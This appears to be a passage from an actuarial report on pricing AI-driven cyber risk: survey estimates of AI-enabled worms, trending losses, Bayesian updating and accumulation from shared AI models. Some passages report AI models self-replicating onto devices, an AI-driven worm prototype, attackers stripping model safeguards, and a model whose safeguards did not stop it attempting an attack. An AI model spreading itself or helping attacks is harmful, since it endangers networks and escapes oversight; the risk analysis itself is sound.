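Differing estimates of willingness account for almost all of the gap. If the experts kept their capability estimates but adopted Halstead and Righetti's willingness estimates, their 38% would fall to 3%. Halstead and Righetti moved their capability estimates toward the survey's wherever they thought the evidence was ambiguous, so the agreement on capability is weaker evidence than it would be if the two sets of estimates were independent.

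No major destructive worm appeared from 2018 to 2025, which favours the lower figures. The chance of such a gap would have been only 2% if the annual chance of a worm had been 38%, compared with 9% at an annual chance of 26% and 71% at 4%. Halstead and Righetti calculate a historical rate of about 13% a year from the two worms since 2009, but both depended on the same leak, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

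### Comparing the two routes to a total

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the overall risk for 2026 directly. Their median answers were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI had the capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms | $15 billion | $10 billion |
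| The same, if AI had the capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm therefore roughly triples, and expected damage rises three- to fivefold. The capability adds $52 billion to expected damage based on the experts' median answers and $23 billion based on the superforecasters', far more than the model's estimate of $1–10 billion.

Part of the difference arises because the direct estimates include every destructive worm in the year, while the model counts only the first. Halstead and Righetti also report the median of their simulations, and the mean can be about three times the median when damage ranges from $1 billion to $150 billion.

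The respondents also seem to have imagined much larger losses. A 5% chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more gives an expected loss of $10 billion only if such worms cost about $200 billion on average, which is above the top of Halstead and Righetti's range. Both groups put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at about 0.1%. If the typical loss in that range were $3 trillion, this chance alone would add about $3 billion to the expected loss.

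Halstead and Righetti find the direct baselines implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. This comparison is weaker than it seems because a short record of heavy-tailed losses usually misses the largest ones. A 1-in-15 annual chance of a $150 billion worm would cost an average of $10 billion a year, but there would be a 31% chance of seeing no such worm in 17 years. The baselines' implied average of $200 billion is a better reason to doubt them.

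The relative increase is more consistent than the dollar amounts, but it isn't independent confirmation that the hardest component is what holds attackers back, because every respondent had read a 16-page version of the study before answering.

### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The survey compared unrestricted release with two other policies. Under one, the developer keeps control of the model, trains it to refuse to help with attacks and tries to stop users getting around the refusals. Under the other, four large software companies and three vetted security organisations get unrestricted access four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

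Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers. Skilled attackers might steal the model, remove its protections and sell its services to others. Even perfect safeguards could only lower the experts' estimated chance of a $10 billion worm from 41% back to the 12% baseline, a reduction of about 70%. Giving defenders early access could in principle push the risk below the baseline, because they would also fix flaws that attackers could have found without AI.

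Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. Defenders have to find the flaws and write fixes, and then users have to install them. Halstead and Righetti think users of common software now install 90% of fixes within two weeks to three months. If installation takes three months, defenders would have only one month to find the flaws and write the fixes. Some respondents also objected that attackers would still get the unrestricted model eventually.

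### What has happened since the survey

According to Halstead and Righetti's summary, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach the capability in 2029 and the median expert in 2031, though their main text gives 2030 and 2032. Halstead and Righetti now think these forecasts look conservative because of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026. In one test, Mythos turned a set of known browser flaws into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier Claude model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

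Halstead and Righetti don't think Mythos met their condition. Anthropic at first gave access only to about 150 vetted organisations, and none of the attacks it described had every feature of the hardest component. But they can't rule out that a freely downloadable (open-weight) model of the same ability would meet it. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as the AI Security Institute found, an open-weight equivalent of April's Mythos preview would have been due between August and November 2026. To find out whether it met the condition, researchers would have to give it to moderately skilled hackers and count how many succeeded.

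The estimate leaves out some kinds of worm. In June, *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) described a cheap prototype that uses AI to make decisions human hackers would normally make, although not all experts were alarmed. Its creators kept it in an isolated virtual environment. Unlike older worms, it doesn't depend on a single weakness and can learn as it goes, according to Scientific American. If worms like this can spread through many ordinary weaknesses, attackers may not need the component on which Halstead and Righetti's calculation depends, and the true risk would be higher than their estimate.

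In October, Anthropic warned that small, freely available models might be only months from copying themselves between internet-connected devices without human help. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, gives smart TVs and ovens as examples. An estimator can't apply the cost of a NotPetya infection to these devices, because a disabled oven costs its owner much less than a wiped server costs a company. But there could be far more infections, and a worm that starts on a television might reach more valuable machines on the same network.

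## Updating estimates as AI attackers and defenders improve

An insurer that prices a policy for 2027 works from claims made in 2025 and earlier. Actuaries adjust old losses to the period they are estimating, which they call trending. The adjustment might be a few percent for burst pipes, but for AI-assisted attacks it can matter more than everything else in the estimate.

### Projecting old losses forward

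If attack frequency doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over *t* months. Suppose *d* is six, and the midpoint of the year that produced the claims is 18 months before the midpoint of the policy period. Attack frequency doubles three times in those 18 months, so the actuary multiplies the old frequency by eight.

Frequency also rises while the policy is in force. By the end of the year it is four times the starting rate, and the average over the year, relative to the start, is

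(2^(12/d) − 1) / ((12/d) × ln 2)

which is 2.16 when *d* is six. An insurer that charged for the rate on the day of sale would collect less than half of what it needed. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Average rate during a one-year policy (start = 1) | Multiplier for data centred 18 months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.41 | 64 |
| 4.7 months | 2.75 | 14 |
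| 6 months | 2.16 | 8 |
| 8 months | 1.76 | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 1.44 | 2.8 |
| 24 months | 1.20 | 1.7 |

Insurers often keep the same prices for a year, so the last one-year policies sold at those prices expire two years after the first ones start. If the rate doubles every six months and sales are steady, the average rate over all these policies is 2.16 × 2.16, or 4.7 times the rate on the first day. Shorter policies and fresher data reduce the problem. If a six-month policy starts right after the quarter that supplied the data, the midpoints of the quarter and the policy are only 4.5 months apart, and the multiplier is 1.7.

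When the doubling time is uncertain, an actuary should calculate the multiplier for each possible doubling time and then average the multipliers, rather than average the doubling times first. For example, if doubling times of 4.7 months and 12 months are equally likely, the average multiplier over 18 months is 8.5, but the multiplier for the average doubling time of 8.35 months is only 4.5. The second method underestimates the expected loss because most of that loss comes from the faster doubling time.

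### Where a trend could come from

Tests of AI models provide the most regular measurements. The AI Security Institute gives models hacking tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, later scored well above both trends.

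Other evaluators get similar figures. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI on software engineering, imply 4.2 months. Lyptus used METR's method, which partly explains the agreement.

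The institute found that leaving out any one of the earlier models changes its estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over 18 months, that range means growth by a factor of 12 to 21. The tests also include only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. The 4.7-month estimate therefore describes progress up to early 2026, and these tasks can't show how fast the newest models are improving.

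Simulated company networks are more realistic, but success rates on them can jump from 0% to 100% between models, which is not enough to calculate a doubling time. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the AI Security Institute's hardest network, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

Another candidate is the time attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. The security firm CrowdStrike says the average fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours. US state insurance regulators cite this figure in their annual market report, which is summarised in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). Google's Mandiant puts the average at minus seven days in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), because attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The firms are evidently measuring different things, and a halving time can't be calculated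 for an average that has fallen below zero.

Claims and incident reports are the data closest to what an insurer wants to predict. According to Claims Journal, the insurance broker Marsh told Reuters that its clients reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October. Taken at face value, these counts imply a doubling time of about four and a half months. If incidents occurred independently, chance alone gives that doubling time a 95% range of roughly three to eight months, and at that pace incidents would grow 5-fold to 56-fold over 18 months. The real uncertainty is wider, because one flaw can affect many clients at once and Marsh may have gained clients over the summer. The two counts are good evidence that something rose, but they are not enough to support a projection to 2028.

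### Why a capability trend is not a loss trend

The time to exploitation fell from 2.3 years to 10 hours, which is about 11 halvings. Over nearly the same period, from 2017 to 2025, annual cyber claims at US insurers rose a little more than sixfold. As a rough comparison, claims rose about 18% for each halving, though some of that increase came from growth in the number of policies.

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and each doubling raises attack frequency by 20%, attack frequency rises by a factor of 2.0 in 18 months. It would rise by a factor of 14 if it grew in proportion to task length, and by a factor of 1.2 if each doubling added only 5%. Nobody has measured this percentage, and it probably isn't constant. An AI that can handle 30-minute tasks instead of 15-minute ones may still be useless for a 20-hour attack, while a later doubling could make the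 whole attack possible.

Attackers also need access to the AI. If open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by a constant delay, they follow the same trend at the same rate, but later. The delay has shrunk, though. The AI Security Institute found a delay of 4–7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The midpoint fell by 2.5 months, so users of open models gained that much extra progress. At a 4.7-month doubling time, this adds about 45% to the length of the tasks they can manage, on top of the trend.

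In July, British and American government testers compared the open model Kimi K3 with leading closed American models on a 32-step simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The American models averaged step 28.5, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the closed models had their safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it attempting the attack. The gap in capability available to criminals may therefore have been smaller than the gap in scores.

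Even unrestricted AI doesn't speed up everything a criminal does. Suppose a gang spends 100 hours on each attack, 40 of them hacking and the rest negotiating, laundering money and recruiting. If AI cut the hacking time to zero, the gang could carry out only 1.67 times as many attacks. To carry out many more than that, it would need to automate the other work too or attract new members.

Once attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, how quickly a firm patches matters more than how much faster attackers get. If a firm takes 30 days to install a fix, an attacker who needs 10 hours to exploit the flaw has a window of 710 hours. Cutting the 10 hours to five widens that window by less than 1%. Firms seem to be getting worse at patching. Verizon found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities under active attack, down from 38%.

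Defenders also have AI, and the AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes its use for strengthening systems, investigating intrusions and automating the response. After an intrusion in 2026, the AI company Hugging Face used language models to cut the work of reconstructing the attack from days to hours. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that such accounts don't show that either side has an advantage, because nobody measured attackers and defenders on a common scale.

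Theory doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine published arguments for each side. An actuary needs to know how far AI will shift that balance, and when. Mandiant's data for 2025 are mixed. Victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%, but the median time attackers spent in a network before detection rose from 11 days to 14.

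### Warnings and prices in 2026

In April, Anthropic said that its AI model Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In August, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate threat to the global financial system (Insurance Business, *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning*, 2026). In October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that AI-related cyber risk had risen tenfold, especially since Mythos, as The News International reported in *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up '10-fold'* (2026). The credit-rating firm Moody's had already warned that AI was cutting the time some attacks take from weeks to hours (Recamara, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, 2026).

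According to 吳 (2026), in *AI威脅驟增十倍？*, cyber insurance prices still fell in the second quarter of 2026, by 2% in the United States and 4% worldwide, the twelfth global fall in a row.

These facts conflict less than they seem to. Dimon was speaking of newly discovered vulnerabilities and gave no unit for the tenfold rise. A bank can face ten times as many known flaws without suffering ten times the losses. According to an estimate in the regulators' report, insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyberattacks. Standard cyber policies often exclude or limit cover for fraud in which a criminal tricks an employee into sending money. AI could therefore increase uninsured losses a great deal before cyber insurers noticed.

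A tenfold rise in insured losses would be obvious from insurers' loss ratios, which measure losses as a share of premiums. The loss ratio for US cyber insurers was 53% in 2025. If losses rose tenfold and premiums stayed the same, insurers would pay out $5.30 for every dollar they collected in premiums.

### What explains the falling prices

Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer Everest, thinks the media have exaggerated the danger. According to *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026), he said in June that insurers face "the same arms race" as before AI, and argued that defenders have the advantage. If he is right, cheaper insurance could reflect better defence. The other explanations are that insurers are competing hard for business, that claims from recent attacks haven't arrived yet, or that insurers have misjudged the risk.

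The US loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53% in 2025, which suggests that insurers were cutting prices for some reason other than falling losses. If better defence were the main reason for lower prices, losses should have fallen at least as fast as premiums. The rise doesn't prove that attacks got worse, because an 8% price cut with unchanged losses would have the same effect on the ratio.

The number of claims is a limited guide to changes in risk. US insurers reported 20% more cyber claims in 2025, but 33% more policies, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. But most of the new policies were small additions to other business insurance. Such additions make up 63% of policies but only 4% of premiums, and they probably produce few claims. The number of standalone primary policies, which pay first when a loss occurs, rose 13.6%. If nearly all claims came from these policies, claims per standalone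 policy rose by about 6%. Part of the increase in claims may also be an accounting effect, because the insurer Beazley moved a block of business from an offshore company to the United States that year. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) attributes the apparent growth in premiums to that move.

Among companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, claims to the insurer Chubb fell from about 15 per 100 policies in 2024 to about 10 in 2025, which fits Williamson's view. But the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the cost per 100 policies rose by a third, from $33 million to $44 million. Coker (2026), in *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims*, reports that privacy lawsuits contributed to the higher costs, so better attack tools may not be the reason. For small and midsize firms, the average claim fell by about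 a third, to $142,000. Claims from these firms would have had to become 51% more frequent to keep the cost per policy the same.

Lawsuits also take longer to settle than ransomware claims. The rating agency AM Best says third-party claims are growing and sees signs that insurers will eventually have to raise their loss estimates for past years. Slow claims are therefore a plausible partial explanation. Misclassified claims are a weaker one. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet it isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data, as Hinton notes. Some AI losses fall under other kinds of insurance, but an AI-assisted attack recorded as an ordinary cyberattack still counts toward the cyber total.

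Competition is the best-supported explanation for falling prices, at least up to early 2026. Worldwide prices began falling in 2023, long before Mythos, and the regulators say that insurers still have plenty of capital to offer cover. A 53% loss ratio also leaves room for price cuts. If expenses were 30% of premiums, losses could rise by about a third before insurers lost money.

The case for mispricing rests on more recent events. Insurers base prices mainly on past claims, and one whose claims per policy stayed as stable as Coalition's from 2022 through 2025 will get a trend multiplier close to one. Marsh's count more than doubled between May and October. Kroll's head of incident response said in October that every month of 2026 had brought more attacks than the last, though *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (Hinton, 2026) points out that Kroll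 has a commercial interest, since it sells help to hacked companies. Williamson spoke before most of this increase, which is hard to reconcile with "the same arms race" but is also far short of tenfold.

The 2025 loss ratio can't be used to test claims about Mythos, which came later. The 2026 ratio will be a better test, although *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* quotes an AM Best analyst who warns that the regulators' data omit large companies that insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. If the companies leaving commercial insurers are the more careful ones, the ratio will worsen even if attacks don't get worse.

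### Updating when a quarter's claims arrive

An insurer doesn't have to wait for a full year of results. It can give each possible trend a probability and revise those probabilities each quarter with Bayes' rule:

P(trend | claims) = P(claims | trend) × P(trend) / P(claims)

where P(claims) is the sum of the numerator over all the trends under consideration.

Suppose claims were running at 50 a quarter when the year began. The insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that the rate will stay there, a 30% chance that it will double every 12 months and a 20% chance that it will double every six. In the first quarter, 60 claims arrive. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of exactly 60 is 2.0% with no growth, 4.0% with 12-month doubling and 5.1% with six-month doubling. Multiplying each by its starting probability gives 1.01%, 1.19% and 1.03%, which add up to 3.22%. Dividing each by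 that total gives the new probabilities. In the second quarter, 72 claims arrive, and the insurer repeats the calculation:

| | No growth | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Expected claims, first quarter | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Probability after 60 claims | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| Expected claims, second quarter | 50 | 65 | 85 |
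| Probability after 72 more claims | 1% | 67% | 32% |

The insurer learns little from the first quarter because the three trends still predict similar numbers of claims. After the second quarter, it can nearly rule out zero growth, and its forecast for the second half of the year rises from 158 claims to 206.

This calculation assumes that claims are independent. If each attack hit four policyholders, the 132 claims would represent only 33 separate events, and the probability of no growth would be 25% after two quarters, not 1%.

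Late reports have the opposite effect. If policyholders had reported only 80% of the first quarter's claims by the time of the calculation, the insurer should compare the 60 it has received with 40, 44 and 48, which are 80% of the expected numbers. The probability of six-month doubling after the first quarter then rises from 32% to 64%. An error in the assumed reporting speed can therefore change the estimate as much as the claims themselves, and reporting may well have slowed in late 2026, when investigators were in short supply.

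An insurer can use outside evidence, such as Marsh's count, to help set the starting probabilities. But if some of its policyholders are Marsh clients, their incidents will affect the result twice, once through the starting probabilities and again as claims.

Bayes' rule also can't raise the probability of a possibility that the insurer left out. A single jump to 66 claims a quarter, perhaps after the release of a new AI model, would fit these two quarters slightly better than 12-month doubling does. The jump predicts 132 claims in the second half of the year, and 12-month doubling predicts 169. The insurer should have included jumps of several sizes from the start, since a size chosen after seeing the claims will always fit well. Third-quarter claims would help somewhat in telling the two apart, with 66 expected after a jump and 77 under 12-month doubling, but random variation could easily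 hide a difference that small.

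## Estimating losses that hit many organisations at once

An insurer can estimate each firm's risk correctly and still run out of money if one event causes hundreds of claims, a problem called accumulation. To estimate accumulation, an actuary needs to know which firms depend on the same suppliers, software and AI models, but claims records seldom contain that information.

### Why pooling works and when it fails

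Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the 1-in-200-year total is about $19 million. Selling more policies shrinks the gap between these two totals as a share of the expected total, because the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of policies, as Gomes explains in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026).

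Now suppose that in 1% of years a shared failure hits half the firms, and nobody knows in advance which half. Each firm then has a 0.5% chance each year of a loss from the shared failure. To keep the average the same, the chance of a loss from other causes must fall to about 0.5%.

| Total losses of 1,000 firms | Independent losses | With a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | $10 million | $10 million |
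| Median year | $10 million | $5 million |
| 1-in-50-year | $17 million | $11 million |
| 1-in-200-year | $19 million | about $500 million |

The second portfolio looks safer in almost every year. Ten years of data have a 90% chance of including no shared failure, and an insurer that set its prices from such data would charge about half of what it needed. Selling more policies doesn't help, because even with 100,000 firms the 1-in-200-year total is about $50 billion, still 50 times the expected loss.

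### Mapping shared suppliers

The first step is to list which suppliers each policyholder depends on, including those suppliers' own suppliers. When CyberCube, a company that models cyber losses, estimated the cost of CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, it counted both the firms that used the product and the much larger number of firms that relied on them.

Suppose the shared failure in the example comes from an AI model that all 1,000 firms use. If the firms were instead spread evenly over ten models, each failing independently in 1% of years and hitting half its users, the expected loss would be the same, but the 1-in-200-year total would fall from about $500 million to about $60 million. If all ten models ran on one cloud service, though, the risk of that service failing could raise the total back to about $500 million. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) notes that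 three providers account for over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and that each had a significant outage in 2025.

A firm may not know what it depends on. It could buy a customer-service agent from one vendor and a coding tool from another without realising that both run on the same model. An insurer therefore has to ask vendors as well as policyholders about these dependencies.

### Catastrophe models

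Insurers usually rent a cyber catastrophe model from one of three main vendors. Such a model has four parts:

- **Hazard:** which events could happen, and how often.
- **Exposure:** which insured firms depend on whatever fails.
- **Vulnerability:** what share of those firms would suffer, and how badly.
- **Loss:** what the insurer would pay after deductibles, waiting periods and limits.

The program simulates a year by drawing events at random and adding up the payments. After 100,000 simulated years, the 500th-largest total is roughly the 1-in-200-year loss. Real event sets are large, but three invented events are enough to show a weakness:

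| Event | Annual chance | Firms hit | Loss per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud region fails for a day | 10% | 300 | $20,000 | $6 million |
| An AI model goes offline for a week | 2% | 400 | $150,000 | $60 million |
| Malware spreads through common software | 0.4% | 500 | $1 million | $500 million |

If the events are independent and happen at most once a year, the expected annual loss is $3.8 million and the 1-in-200-year loss is $66 million, the total for a year in which the first two events both happen. Increasing the chance of the malware event from 0.4% to 0.6% adds only $1 million to the expected loss but raises the 1-in-200-year loss to $500 million. Nobody has enough data to tell 0.4% from 0.6%. According to Currat and colleagues, British regulators called on insurers after a 2022 stress test to develop a consensus on how likely such extreme events are.

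Insurers also use fixed scenarios, which have no probability attached, and counterfactuals, which are worse versions of real events. Neither requires an estimate of how often such events happen, but an insurer still has to decide which scenarios it should be able to survive.

### Common shocks and copulas

A common-shock model states the shared causes explicitly. Let *qᵢ* be firm *i*'s yearly chance of a loss from its own causes, *λₖ* the chance that shared cause *k* occurs, and *vᵢₖ* the chance that it then hits firm *i*. If the causes are independent, the firm's total chance of a loss is

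1 − (1 − qᵢ) ∏(1 − λₖvᵢₖ)

In the 1,000-firm example, *λ* is 1%, *v* is 50% and *q* is about 0.5%. The formula gives 1% for each firm, the same as if losses were independent, but a single draw of the shared cause applies to every firm.

A copula describes dependence without naming a cause. If *F* and *G* are the loss distributions of two groups of firms, the copula *C* joins them:

P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

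An actuary can then keep both distributions and change only the way they move together. Two common choices are the Gaussian copula, which comes from the bell curve, and the t copula, which produces more joint extremes. The table uses a correlation parameter of 0.5 for both, and three degrees of freedom for the t copula:

| If one group has a year at least this bad | Chance the other does too, Gaussian | Chance the other does too, t |
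|---|---|---|
| 1-in-2 | 67% | 67% |
| 1-in-20 | 24% | 37% |
| 1-in-100 | 13% | 33% |
| 1-in-1,000 | 5% | 32% |

Tail dependence is the limit of this chance as the years become more extreme. It is zero for the Gaussian copula and 31% for this t copula. An insurer that chose the Gaussian copula would therefore assume its worst losses almost never coincide, even though it had allowed for correlation.

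Claims data can't settle the choice between the Gaussian and t copulas. Both groups would have a 1-in-100 year at the same time about once every 780 years under the Gaussian copula and once every 300 years under the t copula. Adding more firms to the data hardly helps, because the evidence comes from the number of shared events, not the number of claims. Even ten years with no shared failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance of shared failure as high as 26%.

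For AI losses, a common-shock model is probably a better choice than a copula because engineers can investigate its inputs, such as how many firms use a product and how quickly they could replace it. Those inputs are also uncertain, but engineers have no way to investigate a copula's tail dependence.

### When a widely used AI model fails

An AI provider could suffer an outage, withdraw a model, release a faulty update or lose control of the model to an attacker. Customers notice an outage immediately, but a faulty update can go unnoticed. Suppose 400 firms each use an agent that pays 5,000 invoices a week, and an update makes the agents overpay one invoice in 10,000 by $10,000. The combined loss is $2 million a week, but the average firm loses only $5,000. After a couple of months the total would exceed $15 million, but with a $50,000 deductible most firms would still have no claim, so an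 insurer that monitored only its claims would learn of the problem late.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this kind of upstream failure against six conditions for insurability. They judge that it meets two, because the failure is random from the customers' point of view and customers don't control the provider. It partly meets a third, because providers publish some incident history for estimating probabilities. It fails the other three: independent losses, a bounded maximum loss and a premium that both sides would accept.

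Leung and colleagues are right about independence. Their argument is weaker when they call the maximum loss "unbounded in the limit" because the number of affected firms is large and growing. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each paying at most $1 million a year, can't pay more than $1 billion a year in claims. Gomes likewise says that the sum of the caps bounds the total for capped contracts in general. Doubling the number of policies doubles the maximum, but it also doubles the premiums. Leung and colleagues themselves say that contract limits bound the losses from ordinary AI errors, and the same limits would apply if those errors started with the provider.

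The limits protect insurers less than they appear to. One failure may trigger a firm's cyber, professional liability and directors' policies at once, and some of those may contain silent cover, meaning the wording neither grants nor excludes AI losses. A per-claim limit doesn't cap the year's total unless the policy also has an annual limit. These problems raise the insurer's maximum payout, but it is still finite. The more serious problem is how much of that maximum an insurer must expect to pay in a bad year. In the 1,000-firm example, the 1-in-200-year total is 2% of the combined limits when losses are independent and 50% with the shared failure.

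Leung and colleagues also argue that no customer would pay a premium that covered the maximum correlated loss. But insurers normally charge only for expected claims and the cost of holding capital against a bad year, and nobody yet has the numbers needed to tell whether customers would accept that price. Still, none of the 26 insurance products and exclusions in the study publicly offers cover for losses that accumulate across many insurers.

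### Flaws in common software

Currat and colleagues warn that attackers could use a future AI model to exploit unpatched flaws in widely used software, causing losses at thousands of insured organisations at once. The flaw determines how many firms are at risk, but attackers need time to break into each one. For example, a flaw might expose 500 firms, and a gang working by hand might break into 50 before the rest install a fix. If AI let the gang break into 400, the total loss would be eight times as large, assuming the same average loss per firm.

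CyberCube's catastrophe model has a "High" frequency mode for periods when attacks become easier, and the company suggests that the release of Claude Mythos may have begun such a period. An actuary should also raise the share of exposed firms hit per event, because a higher frequency alone doesn't account for an event that hits 400 firms instead of 50.

Losses can also accumulate from many separate attacks rather than one event. Moody's describes such attacks on firms that share a common feature, and says that for some specialised portfolios they are arguably more destructive than the events in a typical catastrophe model.

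### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

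The weaknesses were already a source of accumulation in insurers' portfolios before they were discovered, but the discovery changes the estimated chance that someone will exploit them. Two companies found them independently, which suggests that others could too, though both had unusually capable models and were deliberately looking. Suppose the chance that criminals find and use such a weakness is 0.5% a month. The chance is then 3% over six months and 17% over three years, so the risk depends heavily on the speed of migration.

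Spreading firms over ten AI models or cloud providers wouldn't help much if all of them used the same cryptography. The firms at risk are also hard to count. *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside* (Hinton, 2026) reports that about 21% of the 330,000 companies monitored by the ratings firm Black Kite have at least one internet-facing system that supports post-quantum encryption. The exposed share can't be inferred from this figure, because one protected system doesn't protect a whole company and the joint statement doesn't name the affected algorithms.

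Many of the 21% probably got their protection from a cloud provider without doing anything themselves. Concentration could reduce the risk here, because an upgrade by one large provider can protect thousands of customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are among the eight companies backing a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Insurers price policies for 12 months, but thieves can copy encrypted data now and read it years later. The loss may then fall on a different policy from the one in force at the time of the theft. IBM's John Buselli said nobody had shown him how to price the related risk from quantum computers, according to Hinton's *IBM's Quantum Safety Lead Doesn't Expect A Cyber Catastrophe* (2026). Buselli, whose employer sells quantum-safe tools, doesn't expect a catastrophe but thinks one would hit payment networks.

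### Published loss estimates

Several estimates come from the insurance broker Guy Carpenter, as reported by Carrier Management, Singh (2024) and Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn*. Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, cites two from Lloyd's. The last row gives Henderson and colleagues' extrapolation from recent claims.

| Estimate | Losses counted | Return period | Size |
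|---|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, 2019 | Insured, US | 200 years | over $16 billion |
| Guy Carpenter, three vendors' models, 2023 | Insured, global | 200 years | $15.6–33.4 billion |
| Guy Carpenter, later update | Insured, global | 200 years | up to $46 billion |
| Lloyd's, extreme cloud outage | Economic, global | not given | $15–121 billion |
| Lloyd's, malicious attack | Economic, global | 30 years | $3.5 trillion |
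| Henderson and colleagues | Economic, global | 206 years | $100–250 billion |

The two estimates for extreme economic losses are hard to reconcile. The attack Lloyd's describes is at least 14 times as costly as the event Henderson and colleagues describe, and about seven times as frequent. The estimates of insured losses are closer together, but that may be partly because a few vendors share assumptions. Coalition cites a test that the broker Gallagher Re ran on five models. Some results moved by between −55% and +35% when the input data changed, for example when a firm's industry was missing.

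Estimates in dollars also go out of date as insurers sell more cover. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* puts premium growth at about 5% a year, while prices fell by about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. These figures imply that the amount of cover grew by about a third in two years. If potential losses grew in step, a $46 billion estimate would become about $61 billion before any allowance for AI.

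### What past outages can calibrate

Recent outages caused much smaller losses. CyberCube estimated global insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $400 million to $1.5 billion (Insurance Journal, *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*, 2024). It estimated $38 million to $581 million for the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports a range of $100 million to $1 billion for the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026.

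These losses can't be scaled up in proportion to the length of an outage, because policies have waiting periods. Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* reports that the Amazon disruption lasted up to 16 hours and that most policies had waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours. If a policy pays only for the hours after a 12-hour wait, it covers four hours of a 16-hour outage and 20 hours of a 32-hour outage, so doubling the length of the outage multiplies the payment by five.

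Extrapolating to rare events adds more uncertainty. Suppose we estimate from the outages that a $1 billion insured loss happens about once every five years. A 1-in-200-year event is 40 times rarer, and under a Pareto tail with index α it would cost 40^(1/α) billion dollars. That is $22 billion if α is 1.2 and $77 billion if α is 0.85, the thinnest tail in Henderson and colleagues' range for victim counts. Policy limits would reduce the insured figure, but we can't tell from the outages by how much.

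### Can catastrophe bonds withstand AI attacks?

Insurers pass some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and receive interest, but lose some or all of the money if the insurer's loss exceeds a set amount, called the attachment point. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, explains that most recent cyber bonds apply this threshold to each event separately because investors want exposure to extreme but rare risks.

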